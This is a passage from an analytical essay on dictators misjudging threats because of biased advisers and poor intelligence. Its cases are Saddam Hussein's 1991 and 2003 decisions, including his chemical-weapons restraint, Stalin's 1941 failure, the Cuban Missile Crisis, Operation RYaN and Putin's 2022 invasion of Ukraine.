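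By 1995 Hamdani was convinced that the gap between Iraq and the United States was growing. That December, at a conference attended by Saddam and most of the military leadership, he said that Iraq should give up its heavy divisions, because American aircraft would destroy them, and prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam was furious and said that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead.

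The speakers due to follow Hamdani changed their reports. The air force had been about to tell Saddam that a lack of spare parts and training would finish it by the end of 1996, but instead told him that its capability would increase. Hamdani says that from about this time everyone started lying a lot.

Hamdani's story separates two failures that usually occur together, motivated bias and information failure. Saddam heard Hamdani's warning but rejected it because it contradicted his belief that he had won. A better reporting system would not have fixed that bias. Saddam also caused the information failure. The air force's warning never reached him because his reaction to Hamdani had scared the people who wrote it.

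The order was not always so clear. The exaggerated count of aircraft dates from 1991, and most of the senior commanders who described the war to Saddam had survived it and wanted to avoid blame. Woods and Stout accept that he had little reason to disbelieve his own ministry's numbers. Hamdani also has a personal stake in his account, which presents him as the one officer who told the truth. Still, Saddam's treatment of the Pentagon's report and the memoirs shows the same habit without relying on Hamdani's testimony.

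Saddam had plenty of foreign information about the 1991 war, and he ordered his generals to rewrite it. If false reports had been the whole problem, a foreign government might have corrected his beliefs by sending an envoy with satellite photographs.

### The road to war in 2003

Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam considered coups and uprisings the greatest threat to his regime, followed by Iran and Israel, with the United States last. When Woods asked Iraqi generals to explain this order, the defence minister said that "the closest knife to the belly is the real threat", meaning that a nearby enemy was more worrying than a distant one with better weapons. After the war, Iraq's director of military intelligence told an American interviewer that he had been more interested in Turkey and Iran, an embarrassing admission he could have avoided.

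The ranking owed much to the Shia and Kurdish uprisings of spring 1991, which followed the army's retreat from Kuwait. By the regime's own account, it lost control of all but one province. Saddam came closer to losing power then than at any time during the American bombing. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Woods says that Saddam spent most of the 1990s making sure it could not happen again.

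Saddam's misjudgments shaped how Iraq fought in 2003. In 1991 broken bridges had delayed the troops he sent to crush the uprising, so in 2003 he forbade commanders to destroy bridges without his clear approval. Woods and Stout describe a corps commander whose superiors threatened to execute him if he blew up a key bridge into southern Baghdad, though the Americans were already crossing it. The Republican Guard, which Saddam kept out of the capital in case of a coup, had no maps of the city. He had much of his air force buried in the sand or taken apart and hidden, because he expected to need it after the war.

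Saddam expected the United Nations to stop the Americans from attacking. If they did attack, he thought fear of casualties would limit them to air strikes. If they sent in ground troops anyway, he believed his soldiers' superior spirit would hold them far from Baghdad, and that at worst he would lose the south. In every case he expected to stay in power. In December 2002 Hamdani and some other officers worked up the courage to tell him how unready the army was, but his secretary told them beforehand that they had to make him happy, and they complied.

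Some of Saddam's confidence was understandable, because even a perfectly honest reasoner would have grown more confident after surviving confrontations with the Americans. Suppose he began by thinking it equally likely that they could not overthrow him or that they could but would choose to in only half of confrontations. Surviving one war should have raised his estimate that they could not from 50 to 67 percent, and surviving a second confrontation should have raised it to 80 percent.

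But Saddam had good evidence that he had survived the 1991 war because American forces had not tried to overrun Iraq. Schwarzkopf, their commander, said at the end of the war that they could have done so practically unopposed but had never intended to. By early 2003 an American army was gathering in Kuwait, and President George W. Bush was openly calling for Saddam's removal. In January Saddam was still telling the American public that their country had been stronger in 1991. He did not realise that his rule was ending until well after the invasion had begun.

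This is the strongest evidence so far against Waltz's view that a ruler can see a mortal threat however bad his advisers are. However, it concerns a conventional invasion, and Waltz's claim was about nuclear threats. Saddam's hopes depended on stopping the enemy short of Baghdad, and he would have found it harder to find similar grounds for hope about a nuclear strike. Woods told The Washington Institute that Saddam was a genius at controlling Iraq but incompetent in foreign affairs, largely because he used the same methods there.

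### Why Saddam left his weapons in doubt

On a different reading, Saddam was more calculating and deliberately left doubt about his weapons. Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, led the CIA's search for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion. The 2004 Duelfer report found no stockpiles and concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, chiefly because of Iran. Until then, uncertainty about what he had might deter Iran. It might also frighten people at home, since he had used chemical weapons against the Kurds in the 1980s. Woods calls this strategy "deterrence by doubt" and says it helped Saddam in the region but harmed him with the United States.

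The danger from Iran was real. The two countries had fought an eight-year war when Iraq's army was far stronger. If Saddam had publicly admitted that he had no chemical weapons, he would have told Tehran as well as Washington. On this reading, he made a reasonable choice between two enemies and misjudged only which was more likely to attack. That explains why he thought the ambiguity was worth the risk, but he still misperceived his situation, because his choice depended on how he ranked the two threats.

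The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that the ambiguity about Iraq's weapons was a deliberate bluff. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that a government that has broken its promises cannot easily prove that it has stopped breaking them. If it admits everything, it may get more punishment instead of relief, but if it admits only part, it looks as if it is still cheating. Iraqi leaders disagreed about how much to reveal, and once they had decided, they had trouble getting their own officials to comply.

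Several details in the records fit her account. On a tape from August 1991, Saddam complains that complying with the inspectors only hardens opinion against Iraq. Woods says Iraq had divided its weapons programmes into so many secret compartments that nobody knew all the parts. When Hussein Kamil, who had run the programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995, officials rushed to destroy documents and equipment that might embarrass them, which also destroyed some of the proof that the weapons were gone. Before the 2003 war, Saddam told his people that the inspectors must not find any weapons, meaning there should be none left to find. Lacey says Americans who overheard such orders took them as instructions to hide the weapons.

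None of the Iraqi generals whom Woods interviewed said he personally knew of any weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but a significant number thought Saddam might have some without telling them. One of their reasons was that the CIA seemed so certain.

Woods and Stout suggest that Saddam might have saved himself in 2002 by reaching an accord with Washington, provided that he could stay in power, but it is unclear whether he could have obtained one. Between 1994 and 1998, senior Iraqis repeatedly told Duelfer and his UN colleague Rolf Ekeus that they wanted talks with the United States and would be its best friend in the region, but Washington was reportedly uninterested. Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, so American pressure had some effect on him. By 17 March 2003, Bush was demanding that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours, which gave Saddam no way to comply and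 stay in power.

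## Why Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in 1991

Saddam had chemical and biological weapons in January 1991, when the Coalition began its war to drive him out of Kuwait, but he lost that war without using them. This is probably the closest historical case to what worries people about AI, because a personal ruler with bad information was losing a war and had weapons of mass destruction. He had no scruples about using them. In the 1980s he had gassed Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers, who had no nuclear-armed ally to retaliate on their behalf.

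### What was ready and who could give the order

At a meeting in January 1991, Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use. David Palkki, an editor of the Saddam tapes, described the exchange in a talk at The Washington Institute. Kamil had reason to exaggerate, because he was reporting on his own programme to a man who rewarded good news. But at least some of the weapons existed. Chemical warheads turned up after the war at H-3, an air base in western Iraq, according to a 2002 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *A Pair of Mass Destruction Wild Cards*.

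In the same conversation, Saddam planned for his own death. A commentary published by MTV Lebanon (2013) quotes him promising to leave an order so that, when his forces no longer heard his voice, someone else's voice would tell them to attack their targets. The commentary calls this strong evidence that he had delegated authority in advance, in case a strike on Baghdad killed him. The quote supports a slightly narrower reading, because the missile crews would still have waited for a command. Saddam seems to have been passing the decision to a successor rather than to each crew.

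Authorizing commanders in advance to use these weapons if the ruler is killed may discourage an attack on him, but they could also use them by mistake. Coalition aircraft bombed Baghdad's communications from the first night of the war, and an officer who lost contact might have wrongly concluded that Saddam was dead. Saddam had reportedly given his commanders similar authority in April 1990, before he invaded Kuwait, perhaps to discourage an Israeli air raid. This makes it doubtful that American nuclear threats pushed him into taking this risk, as some critics of those threats claim.

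### Threats from the United States and Israel

The usual explanation for Saddam's restraint is that he feared American nuclear weapons. On 9 January 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, met Tariq Aziz in Geneva and brought a letter from President Bush warning Saddam of terrible consequences for him and his country if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Baker added that the American people would demand vengeance and that the United States had the means to take it. He wanted Aziz to think of nuclear weapons, though he did not mention them.

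According to the Acronym Institute, the United States had hundreds of nuclear weapons aboard ships and submarines in the area. But Bush had privately ruled out using them before the war, even if Iraq used chemical weapons. Baker later called this combination of public threats and private restraint "calculated ambiguity".

Two Iraqis who were in a position to know said that the bluff worked. Avner Golov quotes both in *Nonconventional Deterrence between Three Parties* (2014), an essay for an Israeli research institute. Kamil said in 1995 that Iraq had not decided to use chemical weapons because its leaders realised the retaliation would be nuclear. General Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former chief of military intelligence, told a television interviewer in 1996 that the consequences would have been too severe. But both men had fled Iraq by then, and defectors often tell their hosts what they want to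 hear.

Baker also told Aziz that if Iraq used these weapons, the United States would aim to remove the regime as well as free Kuwait. The Los Angeles Times piece argues that this kind of threat was decisive. It says that American and Israeli leaders made it clear they would respond by trying to decapitate the regime, so Saddam did not use the weapons and stayed in power despite his defeat. This explanation fits a ruler who cared above all about survival, and Washington might really have carried out the threat.

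Because Baker made both threats at the same meeting, it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Sagan (2000) argues that the United States should give up the nuclear threat and commit instead to prompt and devastating conventional retaliation. He fears that calculated ambiguity makes a president more likely to use nuclear weapons inappropriately one day. If Saddam's fear for his regime was enough to restrain him, Washington took that risk unnecessarily.

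Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, and its defence minister, Moshe Arens, also warned that an unconventional attack would cross a red line. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, told CNN that Israel might respond to a chemical attack with unconventional weapons. Golov doubts that Saddam treated these warnings as separate from the American ones, because he hardly distinguished between the two countries. In 2001 Saddam told a Cuban official that Iraq would have hit the White House in 1991 if it had had long-range missiles, but Israel was the closest substitute for America that it could reach.

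Israel also tried to deter Saddam from firing conventional missiles at its cities, but failed. Iraq fired 43 by Golov's count, none with a chemical or biological warhead. Aziz explained in 1996 that Israel could not have done Iraq significant damage beyond what the Coalition was already doing.

### Obstacles on the battlefield

Perhaps Iraq couldn't use its chemical and biological weapons effectively. Coalition aircraft had damaged its supply lines and communications, some of its munitions were unreliable, and Coalition troops had masks and protective suits. These problems may well explain why commanders in Kuwait fired no chemical shells.

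These explanations are less convincing for the missiles, which kept reaching Israel and Saudi Arabia with conventional warheads. Pike (1998) offers a partial answer in *Nuclear Threats During the Gulf War*, noting that Iraq had used both chemical weapons and missiles extensively against Iran but had never combined them. A chemical missile would have been a new step, and Saddam may have doubted that it would work.

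But technical problems could only have stopped officers from carrying out an order to fire these weapons, and no such order from Saddam has come to light. The problems could explain his decision only if he knew about them, and Kamil had just told him that everything was ready. If Kamil's report was false, it made Saddam's restraint harder to explain, because it removed a practical reason for holding back.

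### Why the threats should have had less effect

Palkki argues that the nuclear threat, the threat to the regime and the technical obstacles do not fully explain Iraq's restraint, even together. Much of his evidence concerns what Saddam expected to happen if he did *not* use the weapons.

Saddam told the president of Yemen that Iraq was ready to withstand a nuclear attack. His government had rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad, dispersed the Republican Guard and studied the effects of nuclear strikes. Woods and colleagues list a recording from 29 December 1990 in which the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's highest governing body, discusses civil defence and morale in the face of possible nuclear strikes on Iraqi cities. Palkki thinks Saddam believed that the United States might use nuclear weapons simply because Iraq had taken Kuwait, and was not just planning prudently.

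Saddam had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to topple him. Glaspie, the former ambassador, said it is very hard to persuade someone of anything if he thinks you are irredeemably hostile. A threat to overthrow a leader deters him much less if he thinks you are already trying to do it.

The second deterrence condition compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, so Saddam's decision could have depended on how likely he thought he was to lose power even if he held back. Suppose he valued staying in power at 100, expected to gain 40 from a chemical attack, and thought he would have a 0.8 chance of losing power if he attacked. If he put the chance of losing power without attacking at 0.1, the attack would add an expected loss of 70, and he would refrain. If he put it at 0.5, because he believed the Americans would try to remove him anyway, the attack would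 add an expected loss of only 30, and he would go ahead.

Saddam did not use these weapons, so at least one of the numbers in the second case must be wrong. The 0.5 may be too high. Saddam thought Americans could not bear heavy casualties, and he expected to survive the war, so he could believe that Bush wanted to remove him without believing that Bush would succeed. Gassing thousands of American soldiers might have been the one thing that would make the United States willing to fight its way to Baghdad. On this reading, his contempt for American resolve, which had helped lead him into Kuwait, also gave him a reason not to provoke the Americans further.

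The gain of 40 may also be too high. Iraq fired missiles at Israel partly to draw it into the war and split the Coalition, and a chemical attack might have united the Coalition instead. Saddam could also benefit from the weapons without firing them. Woods and colleagues list a July 1984 tape on which he tells air force officers about the psychological benefits of threatening to use chemical weapons without using them. If he expected to gain only 10 from an attack, he would have refrained even with the risk of holding back at 0.5. But then we would learn less about deterrence from his restraint, because a ruler with little to gain is easy to deter.

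### Golov and Palkki on the same records

In 2013, Golov argued that American and Israeli threats had played only a minimal role in keeping Iraq from using these weapons against Israel. In his 2014 essay on the three-sided contest between Iraq, Israel and the United States, he wrote that Saddam feared a destructive nuclear attack and that Israel benefited from American nuclear power without realising it. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since Saddam could have feared a nuclear strike without that fear deciding what he did, but Golov's emphasis changed considerably.

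Palkki, who thinks deterrence succeeded in 1991 for a variety of reasons, published a response to the 2013 argument. Some of his objections concern details of the evidence. For example, he points out that Golov quoted a passage from a report of a May 2004 interrogation as Saddam's own words, when the passage summarized what Saddam had said.

The same caution probably applies to the statements that MTV Lebanon prints in quotation marks. In them, Saddam says that Iraq did not use the weapons because its sovereignty was not threatened, and that people would have called him stupid if he had used them in other circumstances. He was a prisoner when he said this, thirteen years after the war. His explanation also fits poorly with a tape from 24 February 1991, which Woods and colleagues date to the start of the ground war. As Coalition troops entered southern Iraq, Saddam said that Iraq would fight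 house to house, so he evidently thought the country was in some danger. He may have meant the survival of his regime by "sovereignty", or he may have changed his explanation in the years since the war.

Palkki also corrected Golov's date for the meeting about when to use the weapons. Golov had placed it on 2 January 1991, citing Woods, but Woods put it in early January at one point and in the second week at another. The date matters because Baker delivered his warning on 9 January. If the meeting took place on 2 January, Saddam was already keeping the weapons for an emergency before Baker's warning, so the warning cannot have caused that policy. If it took place a week or so later, he may have been reacting to the warning. Woods and colleagues say "circa second week", which leaves both possibilities open.

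Golov and Palkki interpret Iraq's preparations in case of a nuclear attack differently. Golov cites a September 1990 Iraqi intelligence study of American nuclear capabilities and a large evacuation drill in Baghdad that December as signs of the fear that restrained Saddam. Palkki takes such preparations as signs that Saddam expected he might be bombed whatever he did. A government might hold a drill for either reason, so the drill does not show which interpretation is right.

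Better evidence comes from an instruction that Golov quotes from the start of the air war, under which Iraq would begin with conventional warheads and use its chemical and biological weapons only "in return for the warheads they use". Saving these weapons for a reply made sense only if Saddam thought the enemy might never use unconventional weapons first. So he probably believed that he gained something by holding back. This fits Golov's later position better than his earlier one, and it limits the weight that Palkki's evidence about an expected nuclear strike deserves.

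Bad information may have helped keep the weapons in storage. According to an official Iraqi history, the commander of the Republican Guard reported during the fighting that three of his divisions were in good condition and a fourth was at more than half strength. If Saddam believed this, he had less reason to use the weapons, which he was saving for the regime's last hours, than if he had known how badly the war was going.

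### One warning and three forbidden acts

In his letter, Bush threatened Saddam with the same terrible consequences for using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil fields, or carrying out terrorist attacks on members of the Coalition. Saddam complied only with the first part of this warning. Iraq attempted terrorist attacks abroad, with little success, and its troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, most of them as they retreated.

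The wording of the letter cannot explain the difference. Saddam may have reasoned that nobody would use a nuclear weapon or march on Baghdad over burning oil. Baker had encouraged that conclusion in Geneva by threatening the regime specifically over chemical and biological weapons. The fires were also more useful to Saddam than gas would have been, because the smoke hid his troops from aircraft and the burning denied Kuwait oil that he might not be able to keep.

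Taken literally, the letter gave Saddam no reason to refrain from using gas once he had set the wells on fire, because he had already incurred the full punishment it threatened. He still did not use gas, presumably because he ranked the forbidden acts himself, by how he thought the Americans would really respond to each. That was a fairly sophisticated judgment for a man who was so wrong about how the war would go, and it was correct about the oil, since Bush ended the ground war after 100 hours and left him in power.

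The oil fires were thus a partial failure of deterrence. They are evidence that a forceful threat from a superpower was not enough by itself to restrain Saddam, and they make it less likely that he withheld gas out of general caution. Something specific to chemical and biological weapons held him back, but it could as easily have been their poor military value as the punishment he expected.

### How much one case can bear

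Saddam's restraint disproves the simplest form of the objection to deterrence, that a dictator surrounded by frightened men will use whatever weapons he has. It is much weaker evidence about how often such dictators hold back. Even if rulers in his position used such weapons one time in three, a single case of restraint would not be surprising. We also can't be sure that the threats caused his restraint, because, as Schneider points out in *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* (2009), we can't rerun history without them.

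The case also supports Waltz less than it first appears to. Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make Iraq more cautious. Palkki reports that Saddam expected them to let him pursue a more aggressive policy in the region, especially against Israel. Palkki thinks a nuclear-armed Iraq might not have shown the same restraint in 1991.

Neither the 1991 war nor the 2003 invasion showed what Saddam would do with these weapons once he had nothing left to lose. The Coalition stopped well short of Baghdad in 1991, so the conditions for his emergency order never arose. When an American army did come to remove him in 2003, he no longer had the weapons. The order suggests that he meant to use them if he was about to be removed, when a threat to end his rule would no longer have restrained him.

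## Soviet and Russian misjudgments from 1941 to 2022

The mistakes of Soviet and Russian leaders help to separate the effects of one-man rule from those of ordinary human error, because some of these leaders held far more personal power than others. Nobody could restrain Stalin, whereas Khrushchev's colleagues eventually removed him. Saddam's confrontations with the United States don't allow this comparison, because nobody in Iraq could restrain him in any of them. Moscow has also had nuclear weapons since 1949, which Saddam never had.

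### Stalin and the German invasion

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. German troops broke through the Soviet lines and encircled hundreds of thousands of soldiers, while German aircraft devastated the Soviet air force on the ground. Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings of the invasion, according to one count cited in Donald Steury's *What Stalin Knew* (2006), a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy.

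Stalin's misjudgment in 1941 was a failure of warning rather than deterrence, because Germany was not threatening him to stop him from doing something. It wanted him to stay passive until it attacked, and he did. But he missed a danger that could have ended his rule, so the case bears on whether a badly advised ruler can recognise such a danger.

The information Stalin received depended partly on who ran his intelligence services. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, insisted on telling him the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and the regime had him shot before the end of 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and he prospered. According to a HistoryNet review of Murphy's book, Golikov wrote off warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. In March 1941 he sent Stalin a detailed list of German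 preparations but concluded that talk of an attack that spring was probably a foreign trick.

Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the security police, passed on a plain warning from his Berlin station, which reported on 16 June 1941 that Hitler had made the final decision to attack on 22 June. Fitin recalls in a memoir, published by the Espionage History Archive in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that Stalin summoned him the next day. He writes that he had no doubts about the report because he knew the man who had supplied it. Stalin wrote an obscene note on a report from the same network, calling one of its sources a disinformer.

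Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack him before settling the war with Britain, and the Germans encouraged this belief. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler supposedly assured Stalin that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombers, though Steury acknowledges that some may question their authenticity. Stalin also worried about provoking Germany, so he let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory.

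Steury concludes that Stalin's intelligence departments served him well and that he alone was to blame for ignoring them. This understates the fault of Golikov, who had made the warnings easier to dismiss. But Fitin's report reached Stalin, who rejected it, so frightened subordinates were not the main cause of his misjudgment. As with Saddam after 1991, Stalin's belief came first and determined which officials did well.

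Some of the warnings were also poor. A speaker in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* points out that the warnings gave different dates for the attack, and other intelligence reports described them as British provocations meant to drag the Soviet Union into the war. Steury adds that Murphy counts as warnings some German troop movements, such as those of July 1940, that may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Churchill and Roosevelt both tried to warn Stalin, but he had no particular reason to trust either.

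Stalin's suspicion of a plot made the number of warnings almost irrelevant. Suppose, for illustration, that he initially put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, and thought he had a 90 percent chance of receiving a given warning if an attack was coming and an 80 percent chance if it wasn't. One warning would raise his estimate only to 11 percent. Eighty-seven independent warnings would make him almost certain of an attack. But if he thought all of them came from a single British plot, the other 86 would not change his estimate.

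Stalin knew that Germany was dangerous and was trying to buy time to rebuild his army, but he overestimated how much time he had. His regime survived, although he may have doubted that it would. Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the leadership, later recalled that when he and others went to see Stalin at his country house a week into the war, Stalin seemed to think they had come to arrest him.

Hitler's decision to invade the Soviet Union is closer to a failure of deterrence. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky argues that Stalin put troops near the border as a demonstration of force. If so, it did not deter Hitler, whose intelligence services had badly underestimated the Soviet army. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks. He added that he would have invaded anyway, though this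 may have been bravado. The invasion led to his destruction, and like Saddam in 2003, he did not foresee it.

### Khrushchev and the missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in secret. He feared that the United States would invade the island, and he wanted to quickly narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons. Mikoyan, by then one of his senior colleagues, objected. According to HistoryNet's review of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, Mikoyan said the Americans would easily spot the launchers among Cuba's thin palm trees and then bomb them, probably killing Soviet soldiers. He repeated the warning over the next few days, until Khrushchev told him to stop talking about it.

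Khrushchev then sent Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert. Biryuzov was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, and he reported that the palm trees would hide them. *Blundering on the brink* (Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, 2023) describes how a better-qualified general, Igor Statsenko, flew over the proposed sites in July and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. He and his fellow officers told their superiors at once, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

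Someone above Statsenko seems not to have passed on his report, which is a common kind of information failure. But Khrushchev had already heard the same objection from Mikoyan and had sensibly sent a man to check, who gave him the answer he wanted. Statsenko's report might well have made a difference if it had reached Khrushchev, because he would then have had two experts who disagreed.

Khrushchev also misjudged the American president. According to Library Journal's review of Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, he thought Kennedy was young and, because of the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, open to bullying. A more reasonable ground for his confidence was that Moscow had not protested much when the United States put similar missiles in Turkey and Italy, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

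Kennedy publicly warned Khrushchev in September 1962 not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. By then the operation to send them was well under way, so the warning came too late to affect the original decision. Khrushchev could still have turned the ships round, but he gambled on finishing the deployment before anyone noticed.

An American spy plane photographed the launch sites in October. Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for a week before he announced a naval blockade. Within days, Khrushchev began looking for a way to end the crisis, and on 28 October he agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey.

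Khrushchev seems to have understood the danger well by the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Haas (2023), in *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes him as saying that the important thing was to save those who might still die, not to avenge the dead. Khrushchev refused when Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urged a nuclear attack on the United States. Two days after agreeing to withdraw the missiles, he explained his motives to the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, in a conversation printed in the CWIHP Bulletin, a journal of Cold War documents.

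Waltz's theory fits Khrushchev's retreat. Khrushchev had misjudged Kennedy and wrongly believed that palm trees would hide the missiles, but he did not need good advisers to see that a nuclear war would be a disaster. The theory does less to explain the risks he took before he recognized this. Michael Dobbs (2008) argues that the real danger came from events that neither leader fully controlled. On 27 October, for instance, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow.

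Kennedy had bad information too. The Soviets had delivered 162 nuclear warheads to Cuba, according to History News Network's *New book lays out for the first time the full story*, but American intelligence concluded that warheads had probably never reached the island. If Kennedy had ordered the air strikes that some advisers wanted, he might have started a nuclear war by mistake before Khrushchev could back down.

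### How Operation RYaN invited alarming reports

Twenty years after Khrushchev's aides let him underestimate a danger, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, set up a system that was liable to exaggerate one. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a secret meeting attended by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the main task of Soviet intelligence was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says he had no evidence that NATO intended one. The system became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

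In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where the British government would shelter in a war, watch the people who would make nuclear decisions, and report on blood bank stocks and church leaders' activities. They also looked for lights burning late in government offices and for changes in the price of blood (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nuclear Close Calls*, 2018), although British donors gave blood for free.

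Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described the result as a vicious circle. Stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and headquarters, alarmed by the reports, demanded more. The officers in London gave Moscow what it had asked for without having to lie or flatter anyone.

But unusual things happen all the time. By 1986 the KGB's catalogue had grown to 292 warning signs, including full car parks at the White House, officials leaving a dinner suddenly, and the mass slaughter of livestock. If each sign had a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, headquarters would receive about 15 warnings a month even if nobody was planning a war. To interpret them, an analyst would need to know how many warnings to expect in peacetime and how many signs had not appeared.

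RYaN's effect on Soviet leaders also depended on whether anyone trusted it. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, found doubts in the files of both the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer, Lev Shapkin, worried about misleading signs. The Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, wanted constant checks on whether an apparent crisis was real. In his memoirs he called RYaN a burdensome waste of time. Even Gordievsky said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously.

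### How frightened Moscow was in 1983

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its commanders practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Gordievsky later claimed that on 8 or 9 November the KGB had warned its stations that a real countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed this.

The National Security Archive argues that the fear was real and that senior Soviet officials shared it. After the exercise, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that it was getting harder to tell NATO's exercises from preparations for an attack. American records also describe a military alert in which Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany stood ready around the clock, loaded with nuclear bombs (Nate Jones and David Hoffman, *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*,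 2021). Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe at the time, decided not to respond with an alert of his own. In a 1989 memo, which the National Security Archive published in *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), he asked what might have happened if he had.

Simon Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that there was no war scare. He uses East European archives to show that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. NATO held similar exercises every year, and East German officers knew the script in advance. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war.

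Miles also notes that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use and could best have concealed an attack. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, next met on 15 November and discussed only domestic business. After the Perroots memo was published, Miles replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that the memo does not prove the aircraft were loaded for nuclear war.

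The two sides often rely on the same witnesses. In July 1981 Andropov told the Stasi's chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that he thought an attack was possible, while Miles thinks it shows he believed the Americans understood the risks. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, said that his units went on combat alert but that their commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably an exception among Soviet leaders in fearing a sudden attack, but he also called Cuba the only Cold War crisis that could really have led to a clash between the superpowers.

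American intelligence was divided as well. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf* contrasts a May 1984 estimate, which treated the Soviet alarm as propaganda, with a 1990 report by the president's intelligence advisers, who thought the fear was genuine and their colleagues had underestimated it.

Much of this disagreement is about what "scare" means. The National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that Andropov worried about a war starting through miscalculation. Soviet leaders probably feared that the United States was acquiring the ability to strike first, without believing that it was about to strike in November 1983. But the KGB's archives in Moscow remain largely closed, and no RYaN report from that month has come to light.

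In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, Joseph Torigian (2021) doubts that a familiar annual exercise was much of a test. He thinks we may learn more from a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion at once. If the generals had expected an attack, they would probably have been slower to agree.

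Less than four weeks earlier, however, a false belief had led the Soviets to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. Kryuchkov told the Stasi that everything had pointed to a spy plane and that his country would not have fired on a known passenger flight. On 24 November the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next aircraft that strayed.

The Soviet government of 1983 was not a personalist regime. Andropov, its leader, was gravely ill, and a committee continued to meet without him. RYaN therefore shows that intelligence can become biased without one-man rule. It also did less harm than it might have, because Soviet officials could check with a spy inside NATO and monitor the communications that NATO would have used to order a nuclear strike. Jost expects this kind of protection from agencies with separate sources of information.

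American behaviour had made the fear worse. According to an official history cited by the National Security Archive, the US Navy sent aircraft towards Soviet airspace and turned them back at the last minute to induce paranoia. In the spring of 1983, its planes made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. Torigian notes that Ronald Reagan came to believe the Soviets had been truly frightened, and that this was one reason he sought better relations.

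### Putin's decision to invade Ukraine

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions and tried to seize Kyiv within days. Putin's forces failed to take the city, and he withdrew them from the area at the end of March. McDermott and others attribute his mistake largely to the people around him.

In July 2021, seven months before the invasion, Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that the West had turned Ukraine against Russia. Anyone reporting to him on Ukraine therefore knew which conclusion he favoured. He had also become more isolated during the pandemic, when visitors had to quarantine before meeting him.

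Three days before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian television broadcast a meeting of Putin's Security Council. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West one last chance to negotiate. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing two Ukrainian regions, which Putin had not yet proposed. The meeting was partly staged, and Putin may have treated his advisers differently in private. Still, Naryshkin seems very unlikely to have told him afterwards that the war was a mistake.

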